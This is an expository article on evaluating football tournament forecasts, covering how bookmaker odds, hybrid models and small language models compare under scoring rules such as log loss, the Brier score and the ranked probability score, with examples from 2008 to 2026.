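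Beating the odds is more informative. Over enough matches, it would show that the model had added something to the odds, which could be information about football that the bookmakers had missed or underused, or a correction of a bias. The forest learns from past matches how differences in log-ability relate to goals scored, so it could undo some of the favourite–longshot bias without any other knowledge of the teams.

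The hybrids do give outsiders much less chance than the consensus does. The table shows the combined chances of the 12 teams that each model rated least likely to win, out of 24:

| Tournament | Hybrid model | Bookmaker consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Women's World Cup 2019 | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| Euro 2020 | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Euro 2024 | 3.0% | 7.4% |

If the consensus correction left outsiders' probabilities too high, we would expect the hybrid to lower them, but its cut for Euro 2024 is very large. Even Shin's model, the most severe of the four margin corrections, would only have reduced the combined winning probability of the 11 weakest teams at Euro 2016 from 7.4% to 5.2%. The hybrid may be correcting a real bias or may be too confident in the favourites, and outsiders win so rarely that a few tournaments cannot show which.

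A fairer benchmark for a hybrid would be log-ability alone, run through the same match model for the same tournaments. Both forecasts would then use information from the same date, and any difference in accuracy would come from the hybrid's other inputs and how the model combines them. Comparing the hybrid with match odds instead tests whether a forecast made before the tournament can be as accurate as odds that bookmakers update during it.

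### The 2026 World Cup forecast

The 2026 model uses log-abilities from the odds of 24 bookmakers, together with past results, player ratings, market values and other variables, including Elo ratings. Zeileis and his colleagues trained it on all the men's World Cups and European Championships from 2006 to 2024. Those ten tournaments had 535 matches, almost three times as many as in the training data for the Euro 2024 model.

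Spain was the favourite with a 14.5% chance of winning, followed by England and France with 12.4% each and Germany with 11.2%. The next four were Portugal (8.9%), Argentina (8.2%), the Netherlands (5.6%) and Brazil (4.7%), according to the University of Innsbruck's *2026 World Cup* announcement. The United States, one of the three hosts, had a 1% chance (Zeileis, 2026, *Machine learning gives the U.S. a 1% chance of winning the World Cup*).

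Zeileis considered the title race more open than at previous tournaments, mainly because the larger field added a knockout round. The draw also left more to chance than usual, because the eight third-placed teams that advanced could come from any of 495 combinations of groups, and each combination had its own pairings for the round of 32.

The forecast differed from the odds most noticeably on three teams. Many bookmakers ranked Germany only seventh, while the model ranked it fourth, close behind the leaders. Bookmakers typically ranked Argentina and Brazil higher than the model did.

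A forest does not show which input caused such a difference. GDP per capita is one candidate, since it counted in a team's favour in the Euro 2024 regression and is much higher in Germany than in Argentina or Brazil. If GDP is the cause, the difference would be a weak reason to prefer the model to the odds, because half of the training tournaments involved only European teams, and a pattern among European countries need not hold between Europe and South America. A difference caused by player ratings or market values would be a more convincing reason, because they measure the players themselves.

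## What one tournament can show about a forecast

Spain, the hybrid model's favourite, won the 2026 World Cup. Spain's forecast chance was only 14.5%, so the win is only weak evidence for the model, just as an England win would have been weak evidence against it.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 17% chance happen 17% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. When the favourite has a 17% chance of winning, a well-calibrated forecaster who picks it should be wrong about the champion five times in six. Over ten such tournaments, this forecaster would name 1.7 champions on average and have a 16% chance of naming none. Someone who always picked a team with a 10% chance would name one on average, so counting correct picks could easily rank the worse forecaster higher.

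*Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions* (Ekstrøm, Van Eetvelde and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecast that made Germany the favourite to win the 2018 World Cup, with a 13.5% chance. The forecast looked bad when Germany went out in the group stage, but it had also given an 86.5% chance that Germany would not win, so a fair test has to score the probabilities.

### Scoring the probability of the winner

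The simplest such test is log loss (also called the log score) on the champion, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave the team that won. A forecaster who gave the champion 20% scores 1.61, one who gave it 10% scores 2.30, and one who gave it 0% gets an infinite loss. The score doesn't depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other teams, or on whether the favourite lost in the final or the group stage.

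A forecast's score from a single tournament can be misleading. Portugal won Euro 2016 after bookmakers' odds had given it a consensus probability of about 1/24, so the odds did no better on log loss than a forecast that gave all 24 teams the same chance.

The Brier score adds up squared errors over all the possible outcomes:

Brier score = Σ (probability of outcome i − result i)²

The result is coded as 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. In an example from Vovk and Zhdanov, a forecaster gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the first one happens. The squared errors are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16, so the score is 3/8. The worst possible score is 2, though some authors halve the total.

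Unlike log loss, the Brier score depends on the probabilities given to outcomes that did not happen. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives Brazil a 55% chance of winning and puts the other 45% on a draw. Another gives Brazil 50%, a draw 30% and Ghana 20%. If Brazil wins, the second forecaster gets the better Brier score (0.380 against 0.405) despite giving Brazil a lower chance of winning, which MacKay finds rather unfair.

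The Brier score is also insensitive to errors about outsiders. If Albania had won Euro 2016, a forecast that gave it a 0.05% chance instead of 0.17% would have had a squared error only 0.002 higher, but a log loss more than 1 higher. Log loss is therefore a stricter test of long odds, and one surprise champion can largely determine a forecaster's average log loss.

### Scores that count near misses

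The ranked probability score (RPS) treats the results of a match as ordered, with a draw between the two wins. It compares cumulative probabilities with what happened:

RPS = ½ × [(P(win) − W)² + (P(win or draw) − D)²]

Here "win" means a win for the first team. W is 1 if that team won and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if it won or drew and 0 if it lost.

Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules for assessing probabilistic football forecasting*, argue that football needs a score of this kind. A team leading by one goal is one goal from a draw but two from defeat, so if it wins, probability placed on a draw should count as a smaller error than probability placed on a defeat. In one of their examples, two forecasts give the first team a 60% chance of winning. Forecast A gives a draw 30% and a defeat 10%, while forecast B gives a draw 10% and a defeat 30%. If the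 team wins, the two forecasts get the same log loss and the same Brier score, but A gets the better (lower) RPS, 0.085 against 0.125.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, rejects this argument because a single result cannot show which forecast was closer to the true probabilities. He considers another of Constantinou and Fenton's examples, in which one forecast gives 57% for a win, 33% for a draw and 10% for a defeat, and the other gives 60%, 20% and 20%. Even if a win were certain, the first forecast would get the better ranked probability score (RPS), although it gives a win the lower probability.

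Wheatcroft also ran a simulation using odds from 39,343 English matches. He treated one match's probabilities as the truth, used similar probabilities from another match as a rival forecast, and drew a result at random. After many such matches, log loss identified the true probabilities most reliably. When the two forecasts were very similar, the Brier score was the second most reliable and the RPS the least.

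Statistical theory would predict this, because a difference in log loss is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the most powerful way to choose between two fully specified hypotheses when one of them is true. In practice both forecasts are wrong, and Wheatcroft does not settle which kinds of error each score penalizes least. The RPS remains common in football research. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) uses it as the main measure and also reports log loss and the Brier score, so readers can check whether the conclusion depends on the choice of score.

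Ekstrøm and colleagues extend the RPS to a whole tournament. Their tournament rank probability score (TRPS) needs the chance of each team finishing in each position. The 2018 World Cup had seven distinguishable positions: first, second, third, fourth, losing quarterfinalist, eliminated in the round of 16, and eliminated in the group stage. With T teams and R positions, the formula is:

TRPS = 1/(T × (R − 1)) × Σ (predicted chance of finishing at position r or better − actual)²

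The sum covers every team and every position except the last, because every team finishes there or better. "Actual" is 1 if the team finished at that position or better, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the calculation for one of Ekstrøm and colleagues' examples, with four teams and three positions (first, second, and a shared third place).

| Team | Predicted chance of first | Predicted chance of top two | Actual position | Squared errors |
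|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | First | 0.09 + 0.04 |
| 2 | 10% | 60% | Second | 0.01 + 0.16 |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | Shared third | 0.01 + 0.09 |
| 4 | 10% | 30% | Shared third | 0.01 + 0.09 |

The errors add up to 0.50, and dividing by 4 × 2 gives a TRPS of 0.063. Giving every team the same chances would have scored 0.219. If teams 1 and 2 had swapped places, the forecast in the table would have scored 0.213, and a forecaster certain of the original order would have scored 0.25, which is worse than equal chances.

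The TRPS can distinguish a good forecast from one that gives every team equal chances after a single tournament. Ekstrøm and colleagues simulated knockout tournaments with 32 teams. Even in the version with the smallest differences in strength, a forecast based on the true strengths beat the equal-chances forecast 96% of the time. In the same simulation, a forecast that ranked the teams correctly by strength but treated that order as certain did worse on average than equal chances.

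For a forecast based on winning odds, the TRPS also tests the match model behind the inverse tournament simulation. Weights can make the top positions count for more. If all the weight is on first place, the TRPS equals the Brier score for the champion, divided by the number of teams.

The crudest way to compare a forecast with the final standings is rank correlation. If d is the difference between a team's predicted and actual rank, and there are n teams, the correlation is:

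1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

If the top two of four teams swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. A good ordering of the whole field raises the score, but the probabilities don't affect it, so a forecaster who gives Brazil 17% can get the same score as one who gives it 90%. Ties are also a problem, since half the teams at the 2018 World Cup went out together in the group stage. Wunderlich (2022), in *Sports forecasting*, counts rank correlation among the simplest measures in the field, citing Leitner and colleagues' 2010 article as an example, and considers the measure inadequate for probabilistic forecasts.

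### How many tournaments it takes

Suppose forecaster A gives the teams probabilities p, forecaster B gives them q, and A is exactly right. If team i wins, A's log loss is lower than B's by ln(p_i/q_i). A's expected lead from one tournament is therefore:

K = Σ p_i × ln(p_i/q_i)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

The lead also varies by luck, and its variance can be estimated from the relative difference between the forecasts, e_i, defined by q_i = p_i × (1 + e_i). When the differences are small, ln(p_i/q_i) is about −e_i + e_i²/2. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the average of e_i, weighted by p_i, is zero. K is therefore about ½ Σ p_i e_i², and the variance of the lead is about Σ p_i e_i², or 2K.

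After N tournaments, A's expected lead is NK and its standard deviation is √(2KN). The expected lead equals two standard deviations when:

N = 8/K

For K = 0.05, the test would require 160 tournaments. The men's World Cup and European Championship together provide one every two years, so it would take 320 years.

A divergence of 0.05 corresponds to a typical relative difference of about 32% in a team's chances, such as 10% against 13%. Even with a disagreement this large, B would be ahead about 31% of the time after ten tournaments, the number of men's World Cups and European Championships from 2008 to 2026.

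These figures are illustrative, and most of their assumptions understate the number of tournaments needed. They assume that A is exactly right, that K is the same every time and that tournaments are independent. If both forecasters are wrong, the better one's expected lead is usually smaller, so more tournaments are needed. The criterion is also lenient, because A's actual lead would fall short of two standard deviations about half the time. A would need about 320 tournaments to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

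A much cruder forecast, such as one that gives all 24 teams equal chances, is easier to rule out. If the consensus probabilities from bwin's Euro 2016 odds were exactly right, their expected lead over equal chances would be 0.74 per tournament, with a standard deviation of 1.04. The expected total lead would reach two standard deviations after about eight tournaments.

### What match results add

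A World Cup has one champion but many matches, 64 in 2018 and 104 in 2026. The match results, including shootouts, determine the champion. So if forecasters' winning probabilities follow from their match probabilities, scoring every match gives the better forecaster an expected lead in log loss at least as large as scoring only the champion does, and usually larger.

The formula for N also works for matches. Suppose A gives the three possible results of a match 45%, 27% and 28%, B gives them 40%, 28% and 32%, and A's probabilities are correct. K is then 0.0058, so it takes about 1,400 matches with disagreements of this size to separate A from B. That is about 22 tournaments of 64 matches or 13 of 104.

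One tournament is also too short to reliably identify the best forecaster in a contest. Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup*, ran an online contest in which 57 entrants forecast all 64 matches. They then simulated the results 100,000 times, treating the winner's probabilities as the true ones. Although this made the winner the best forecaster, it came first in only 28% of the simulations. They repeated this with the third-placed entry, an average of the odds from the three betting sites with the best scores so far. Even when its probabilities were exactly right, this entry won only 5.8% of the time, presumably because some entrant with similar probabilities usually got lucky. To win 95% of the time, the original winner would have needed about 576 matches and the betting-site average about 1,024.

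These calculations treat matches as independent tests. That may be reasonable for the results, but a team's strength estimate affects the forecasts for all its matches, so a method that overrates Germany will probably do so in every match they play. At the 2026 World Cup, each match shared a team with 7.6 other matches on average. If the difference between the forecasters' scores had a correlation of just 0.05 between two such matches, the 104 matches would provide about as much information as 75 independent ones.

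Ding and colleagues found that in 2026, teams with a market probability of around 62% won 78% of their matches, which made all four AI models in their study look underconfident. One tournament cannot show whether the market had a lasting bias or whether there were just unusually few upsets.

The usual way to estimate this kind of uncertainty is to resample the data in blocks. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026), whose model updates its forecasts every minute, resamples whole matches because forecasts within a match are correlated. The equivalent for strength estimates would be to resample whole tournaments, but there are too few tournaments for this to work well.

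Scoring a forecast match by match can also fail to test the team strengths estimated before the tournament. Ekstrøm and colleagues point out that forecasters who update after each round can easily recover from a bad initial forecast. To test the initial estimates, the forecaster should publish probabilities for every possible pairing before the tournament (1,128 pairings with 48 teams) and leave them unchanged.

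### Rules for a fair comparison

Forecasts and odds should be from the same time. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), for example, uses prediction-market prices recorded at the time of each forecast. Ding and colleagues collected their AI forecasts about 24 hours before each match but used opening odds for the knockout rounds, so the models may have had access to news that came out after those odds were set.

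The forecast and the bookmaker's odds should also cover the same outcomes. Ordinary odds on a knockout match cover the result after 90 minutes, while a team's chance of advancing includes extra time and penalties. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) ask AI models for both sets of probabilities and score them separately. For the tournament winner, each set of probabilities should cover every team and add up to 1. Forecasters should not be able to skip difficult matches. Comparing scores match by match removes much of the luck that affects the forecaster and the bookmaker equally.

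The method for removing the bookmaker's margin, the scoring rule and the model's settings all have to be fixed in advance. If an outsider wins, how the margin is removed can decide the comparison. In Ekstrøm and colleagues' analysis of a 2018 forecasting contest, the top two forecasts swapped places depending on whether they were scored with log loss or the TRPS. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* fixes its model settings on 2,280 Italian league matches, then scores its forecasts once on 2,660 later ones.

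Finally, everyone should publish all their forecasts before the first match, so that nobody can adjust them to suit their place in the standings. MacKay learned this from a contest at the University of York during the 2010 World Cup. He was in the lead with a few matches left and made his forecasts more cautious to protect it. His new probabilities were almost the same as the bookmakers', which his closest rival turned out to have been submitting all along. MacKay won by 0.002 on a halved Brier score. By his own rule of thumb, the margin should be more than 0.02 before concluding that the winner is the best forecaster, and he thinks he probably got lucky.

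### Profit and accuracy

Betting profit is an unreliable test of accuracy, because a forecaster can make money with a model that is less accurate than the odds. This is possible because the bettor can choose which prices to take from a bookmaker who has to price every outcome.

For example, suppose two equally good teams play a match that cannot end in a draw. The bookmaker gives one team a 45% chance and, after adding a 5% margin, offers odds of 2.12. A bettor thinks the team has a 70% chance and backs it. The bettor's error is four times the bookmaker's, but the bet returns an average of 1.06 times the stake (0.5 × 2.12), an expected profit of 6%.

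In *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, Wunderlich and Memmert (2020) use simulations and data from three sports to show that betting returns can be a poor measure of a forecast's accuracy. Wunderlich explains in his thesis that a bettor's returns fall as their errors become more correlated with the bookmaker's. A model that closely follows the odds can therefore be accurate but offer few profitable bets. Returns also depend on luck. In data from women's tennis, more than 5% of randomly chosen sets of 100 bets made a profit of at least 10%.

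The AI models in Ding and colleagues' study were almost equally accurate, but their betting returns ranged from −18% to +10%. Much of the difference came from how much they staked and how often they bet against the market favourite. Staking $100 on the favourite in all 104 matches, which requires no forecast beyond the odds, would have made a profit of $1,041, also a 10% return.

A forecaster can also be more accurate than the odds and still lose money. Suppose a bettor spreads their whole bankroll over all the teams in proportion to their own probabilities. If the odds had no margin, the bankroll would be multiplied by the ratio of the bettor's probability for the champion to the market's. The logarithm of that ratio is the bettor's lead in log loss, so K = 0.05 would mean typical growth of about 5% per tournament. With a booksum of 1.15, the same bettor would lose about 9% per tournament.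 Betting only on teams with generous odds might turn that loss into a profit without changing the forecast.

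## How the odds have performed from 2008 to 2026

The team with the shortest winning odds won two of the six men's World Cups and European Championships from 2008 to 2018. The table below shows the bookmaker consensus for those six tournaments. The figures for 2008 and 2010 come from Leitner and colleagues, those for 2012 from *History Repeating* (Zeileis, Leitner and Hornik, 2012), and the rest from the same group's later forecasts, including *Probabilistic forecasts for the 2018 FIFA World Cup* (Zeileis, Leitner and Hornik, 2018). For 2026, the table uses prices from the prediction market Polymarket on 25 May, 17 days before the opening match, as listed by the website wtksports. The last column shows the chance the winner would have had if all teams had been equally good.

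| Tournament | Favourite | Winner | Winner's rank in the odds | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 2008 | Germany, 17.6% | Spain, 12.3% | 2 | 6.3% |
| World Cup 2010 | Spain, 17.9% | Spain, 17.9% | 1 | 3.1% |
| Euro 2012 | Spain, 25.8% | Spain, 25.8% | 1 | 6.3% |
| World Cup 2014 | Brazil, 22.5% | Germany, 13.4% | 3 | 3.1% |
| Euro 2016 | France, 21.5% | Portugal, 4.1% | 7 | 4.2% |
| World Cup 2018 | Brazil, 16.6% | France, 12.1% | 4 | 3.1% |
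| World Cup 2026 | France, 18% | Spain, 17% | 2 | 2.1% |

The Euro 2008 figures come from a report published in October, after the tournament, which used a different model from the one used in May. They can be checked against bookmakers' prices from the opening day. SoccerNews' *Germany to win the Euros* listed Germany at 7/2 and Spain at 11/2 (decimal odds of 4.5 and 6.5). The booksum over all 16 teams was 1.146, and the consensus correction gives probabilities of 19.7% for Germany and 13.5% for Spain. The later model therefore did not make the odds look better than they were.

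The table leaves out Euro 2020, the 2022 World Cup and Euro 2024 because by then the group's main forecast was a hybrid model. Italy, Argentina and Spain won those tournaments, and none was the betting favourite. The hybrid model's favourite in 2022 was Brazil, with about a 15% chance of winning, according to the Technical University of Munich.

### Were the probabilities about right?

The favourites' probabilities for the seven tournaments add up to 1.4, so if they were well calibrated, one or two favourites should have won, and two did. If the favourites in the three missing tournaments each had a 15% to 20% chance, the expected number of wins over all ten is about 1.9, and the actual number is still two. The two numbers agree well, but with so few tournaments, any number of wins from zero to four would have been unremarkable.

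One of the four favourites won in six of the seven tournaments, and the only exception was Portugal in 2016. The four favourites typically had a combined chance of around 60%, so we would expect them to win about four of the seven. If that 60% is accurate, they would win six or more about 16% of the time.

The consensus had an average log loss of 2.08 over the six tournaments from 2008 to 2018, the same as giving the winner a 12.5% chance every time. Giving all teams equal chances would have averaged 3.19. The difference over the six tournaments totals 6.6, about two and a half times the standard deviation that luck would produce, so the record is long enough to show that the odds beat a forecast of equal chances.

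The average log loss is also slightly lower than the odds implied. If the consensus had been exactly right, its expected log loss would have been about 2.5 in 2014 and 2.4 in 2016. The winners therefore had slightly shorter odds than expected, but the difference is less than one standard error.

Some teams with a high probability of winning the title still went out early. The Netherlands were third favourites for Euro 2012, with an 11.3% chance, and lost all three of their group matches. Costa Rica had about a 0.05% chance of winning the 2014 World Cup, but won a group containing three former champions and reached the quarterfinals. That run was less extraordinary than it looks from the title odds, because even the weakest teams had about a 20% chance of getting through the group in the simulation by Zeileis and colleagues.

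### Elo and FIFA ratings at Euro 2008

Leitner and colleagues found that the odds did better than the Elo and FIFA ratings at Euro 2008. Germany and Spain, the two teams with the highest winning probabilities, met in the final. Italy, the favourite according to both ratings, had a winning probability of only 10.6% in Leitner and colleagues' May report and lost to Spain on penalties in the quarterfinals.

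The same report shows one way the odds add information. Bookmakers rated the hosts, Austria and Switzerland, much higher than the ratings did, presumably because they allowed for home advantage. Both hosts went out in the group stage, so the adjustment did not help in 2008.

The published probability of a final between Germany and Spain was 13.9% in the May report, 20.2% in the October report and 20.5% in the 2010 journal article. Leitner and colleagues changed their model between May and October, which may explain why the figure rose, but not why it is so high.

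Germany and Spain were in opposite halves of the draw, so the chance of this final is the chance that Germany reaches it multiplied by the chance that Spain does. If Germany would win at least half of the finals it reached, a 17.6% chance of the title means at most a 35% chance of reaching the final. The same reasoning gives Spain at most a 25% chance, so the product is less than 9%. In 2012, when both teams had much higher winning probabilities, the group put the chance of the same final at only 8.9%, although that draw also allowed the teams to meet in a semifinal. Even the 13.9% from May looks too high, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. Ranking the two finalists first and second was a success for the consensus, but the 20% figure is not good evidence of the probability that the consensus implied for this final.

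### Where odds and Elo disagreed

Another way to test the odds is to look at the few teams that they and the Elo ratings rank differently. In 2014, the standouts were Argentina and Belgium, which were much stronger in the odds than in the Elo ratings. Argentina reached the final and Belgium the quarterfinals, so the odds did well on these two teams.

At Euro 2016, the odds implied a better chance for Wales than Elo ratings did, and worse chances for Ukraine and Portugal. Wales reached the semifinals and Ukraine lost all three group matches without scoring, which supports the odds, but Portugal won the tournament. Zeileis and colleagues had singled out these three teams before the first match, so the comparison is fair, but three teams is a very small sample.

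Other forecasts sometimes did better than the odds further down the ranking. Topend Sports' *2010 World Cup Predictions* compares several. The investment bank Goldman Sachs made Brazil the favourite with 26.6% and gave Spain, the eventual champion, 15%, which was less than the odds gave it. But Goldman's next two teams were the Netherlands and Germany, who finished second and third, while the next two in the odds were England and Argentina, who both went out before the semifinals.

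### The 2018 World Cup in detail

After the 2018 World Cup, Zeileis calculated rank correlations between several forecasts and the teams' final positions:

| Forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Log-abilities from the odds | 0.710 |
| Winning probabilities from the odds | 0.704 |
| Winning probabilities simulated from Elo ratings | 0.594 |
| Elo ratings | 0.592 |
| FIFA ranking | 0.411 |

The odds had the highest correlation, but 32 teams are too few to measure a correlation precisely. A rough 95% interval for the winning probabilities runs from 0.47 to 0.85. Lucky results affect all the forecasts in similar ways, so the comparison between them is more precise than that interval suggests, but a lead of 0.11 over Elo in one tournament is still weak evidence that the odds are better. Correcting for the draw barely changed the order of the teams for either the odds or Elo.

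*Evaluation of the 2018 FIFA World Cup forecast* also compares the forecast probabilities with the results of 63 matches, sorted by the stronger team's chance of winning. Where this chance was above 58%, the stronger teams won about as often as forecast. In the more even matches, they won slightly more often than forecast.

In the evaluation, Zeileis and his colleagues name one clear exception, Germany, which had an 89.1% chance of reaching the round of 16 but came last in its group. They conclude that expectations about Germany were "clearly wrong". This seems too harsh. Germany was one of four teams with a chance above 85%, along with Brazil, France and Spain. Even if all four probabilities were exactly right, there was a 40% chance that at least one of these teams would go out in the group stage. Across all eight groups, the forecast implied that one or two of the favourites would fail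 to advance, and only Germany did. Bookmakers may still have overrated Germany, but a single failure cannot establish that.

The group-stage probabilities for all 32 teams suggest a different problem:

| Forecast chance of advancing | Teams | Expected to advance | Actually advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 11 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 40% to 60% | 7 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Below 40% | 14 | 4.1 | 1 |

Of the 14 teams in the bottom category, only Japan advanced. The forecast seems to have overestimated the weakest teams' chances, perhaps because of the odds or the model that converts them into match probabilities. The result could also be luck, since there was about a 6% chance that no more than one of these teams would advance even if the probabilities were right.

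Several famous upsets at the 2018 World Cup had a sizable chance of happening, according to the odds. Belgium had a 40% chance of beating Brazil, and Russia had a 33% chance of beating Spain. Argentina had a 51% chance of going out before the quarterfinals.

### A case where the FIFA ranking did better

The strongest published evidence against the odds comes from single matches. *Analysis of the predictive qualities of betting odds and FIFA World Ranking* (Wunderlich and Memmert, 2016) compares Betfair match odds with the FIFA ranking at the 2006, 2010 and 2014 World Cups. It has odds for 183 of the 192 matches.

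To compare the two, they first turned ranking points into probabilities. They assumed that the team with more points would score more goals, and set the total goals per match to the average from the previous World Cup. For the 2010 final, this gave Spain (1565 points) 1.43 expected goals and the Netherlands (1231 points) 0.82. A Poisson model then put the chances in normal time at 51.5% for a Spain win, 28.6% for a draw and 19.9% for a Netherlands win.

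The table converts their results to average log loss per match. The last column is for a forecast that gives both teams the same chance of winning in every match and takes the share of draws from the previous World Cup.

| World Cup | Matches | Betfair odds | FIFA ranking | No team information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 55 | 0.813 | 1.105 | 1.088 |
| 2010 | 64 | 0.990 | 1.003 | 1.093 |
| 2014 | 64 | 0.992 | 0.945 | 1.088 |

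The odds were much more accurate than the FIFA ranking at the 2006 World Cup, when the ranking did no better than a forecast made without any information about the teams. FIFA changed its ranking formula after that tournament. The two forecasts were close in 2010, and the ranking was more accurate in 2014. Wunderlich and Memmert report that the ranking's advantage was statistically significant in 2014 (p < 0.02) and over 2010 and 2014 together (p < 0.05). They had expected the odds to be more accurate, and they hesitate to conclude that the ranking is better in general.

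The significance test probably overstates the evidence. Its p-values match those of a standard likelihood-ratio test, which compares a model with a simpler version of itself. The odds and the ranking are two separate forecasts, so that test does not apply. Luck could also explain the ranking's lead of 2.1 in total log loss over 128 matches. If the forecasts typically differed by a fifth on the probability of a result, such as 40% against 48%, a rough calculation gives the difference in total log loss a standard deviation of about 2.3.

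Wunderlich and Memmert also used the odds to adjust the ranking, so that the average gap between favourites and outsiders in the group stage matched the gap in the betting market. The ranking still determined which team was stronger, but the overall confidence of the forecasts came from the odds. Wunderlich and Memmert acknowledge this dependence and report that their results are not very sensitive to the adjustment.

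They also counted the goals that each method's favourites scored. In 2014 the ranking's favourites scored 103 goals and the market's scored 96. The market favoured Brazil in all seven of its matches, including the semifinal that Brazil lost 7–1 to Germany. The ranking favoured Germany in that semifinal, which accounts for six goals of the seven-goal difference. The ranking also had a better log loss, but that came from matches without Brazil.

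FIFA's ranking did well in 2014, but in 2018, with the same formula, it had the lowest correlation with the final standings. The 2014 result may therefore have been mostly luck, but it still shows that a simple public ranking can outperform the odds over a whole World Cup.

### Tipsters, crowds and other sports

Studies with larger samples generally favour the odds. Spann and Skiera (2009) compared prediction markets, betting odds and tipsters on several hundred matches in Germany's top league. The markets and the odds were about equally accurate, and both were far better than the tipsters. Wunderlich and Memmert also cite studies in which odds beat rankings in tennis and American football, and one in which Betfair's prices predicted European league matches better than bookmakers' odds.

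Tennis has so many matches that it allows a stricter test of the odds against Elo. Kovalchik (2016) tested 11 published models on 2,395 men's singles matches from 2014, with bookmakers' odds as the benchmark. An Elo system from the website FiveThirtyEight was among the best and was competitive with the bookmakers in matches involving the top players. A good rating can therefore come close to the odds when players compete every week, but national football teams do not play that often.

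Football expertise seems to help surprisingly little in predicting results. Wunderlich and Memmert cite research, including a study of the 2002 World Cup, in which experts predicted results no better than laypeople. Averaging many people's opinions can do better, but when those people can see the odds, their opinions are hard to separate from them. In Inácio and colleagues' contest on the 2018 World Cup, only two of the 57 entries beat the average of the betting sites.

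### The 2026 World Cup

Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, and France and England were the other semifinalists. Before the tournament, forecasters mostly agreed on which teams were strongest but gave Spain quite different chances. The data company Opta and the University of Innsbruck's hybrid model made Spain the favourite. So did a model in the University of Liverpool's *Is it Euro 2024 all over again?* (2026), which predicts matches from the quality of individual players and how they are likely to interact.

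| Forecast | Date | Favourite | Spain | England | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opta | 13 May | Spain | 17% | 11.8% | 1.77 |
| Polymarket | 25 May | France | 17% | 11.2% | 1.77 |
| Hybrid model | 3 June | Spain | 14.5% | 12.4% | 1.93 |
| Liverpool model | 12 June | Spain | 26.1% | 17% | 1.34 |

The hybrid correctly made Spain the favourite and Polymarket did not, but Polymarket gave Spain a higher probability and so has the better log loss. The difference is small and depends partly on the market's margin. If Polymarket's prices for all the teams added up to 1.05, Spain's chance would be 16.2% and about a third of the market's lead would disappear. The hybrid also came out nine days later, so it could use more recent information.

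The Liverpool model scored best because it gave Spain a higher probability of winning than the others did. It would have scored worse if another team had won, because it gave the 46 teams other than Spain and England a combined probability of only 57%. It also used only 1,000 simulations, so chance alone could move Spain's figure by a percentage point or two. The university published the forecast the day after the opening match.

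The semifinalists were the four teams with the highest prices on Polymarket. Argentina was fourth, at 8% to 9%. The hybrid gave Argentina nearly the same chance, 8.2%, but ranked it sixth, behind Germany and Portugal. Former players also did well, as they favoured Argentina, according to Euronews' *World Cup 2026* (2026).

The hybrid had differed from the bookmakers mainly by rating Germany higher and Argentina and Brazil lower. The results favoured the bookmakers on all three teams. Argentina reached the final, Brazil won a knockout match before going out in the round of 16, and Germany lost in the round of 32. But the market had given Germany an 84% chance of winning that match, so the loss is weak evidence that the hybrid had overrated Germany.

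Market odds also did not predict Spain's route to the title. Just before the semifinals, they implied a 60% chance that France would beat Spain. Multiplying Polymarket's probabilities for Spain's five knockout matches gives a 9.6% chance of winning all of them, well below Spain's 17% chance of winning the title before the tournament. Spain had to beat stronger opponents than a typical champion would have faced.

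### Language models against Polymarket

AI language models can also forecast matches, but they are a useful comparison only if they do not copy the odds. Forecasts from the four models that Ding and colleagues tested closely followed the market. They differed on the likely winner in only eight matches, and the market odds were close to even in all eight.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* reports a more independent test. It used three small models without internet access (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). The models received only the team names and the question format. Their training data ended between May 2024 and July 2025, so it included nothing from the final year of preparation.

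The models forecast the winners of the 12 groups and the 32 knockout matches before each round began. For each of these 44 events, the researchers collected 12 independent forecasts, four from each of the three models. They then formed four groups, each with one instance of every model, and had each group discuss the event in up to ten rounds of short messages. The groups tried to agree on a winner and a probability, and they reached agreement in 175 of the 176 discussions.

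At the same time, the researchers recorded Polymarket's prices and divided them by their sum, which averaged 1.0075. They scored every forecast on the probability it gave to the market's favourite, using the squared error. In a knockout match this is the same as scoring either team, but in a group it ignores how the forecast divides the remaining probability among the other three teams. The average errors, calculated from the paper's appendix, are:

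| Forecast | Group winners (12) | Knockout matches (32) | All events (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.170 | 0.163 | 0.165 |
| Models after discussion | 0.162 | 0.181 | 0.176 |
| Independent models | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.184 |

Discussion made the models more accurate in 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016). The market had a lower average error than the models after discussion, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). The paper also reports a Bayes factor of 3.63 in favour of no difference, meaning the results were 3.63 times as likely if the market and the models were equally accurate as under the paper's assumptions about how they might differ. It calls this moderate evidence of equal accuracy.

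After discussion, the market's average lead over the models was 0.011, with a 95% interval from about −0.010 to 0.032. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with a market lead about four times as large as the 0.008 improvement from discussion.

The market's lead came entirely from the knockout matches, as one would expect if its advantage was recent information. By then, traders had seen every team play at the tournament, while the models had no information from those matches. The models scored better on the groups, but without the United States' group the market would have been slightly ahead. Polymarket gave the United States a 37% chance of winning that group, the models gave it 49% after discussion, and the United States won.

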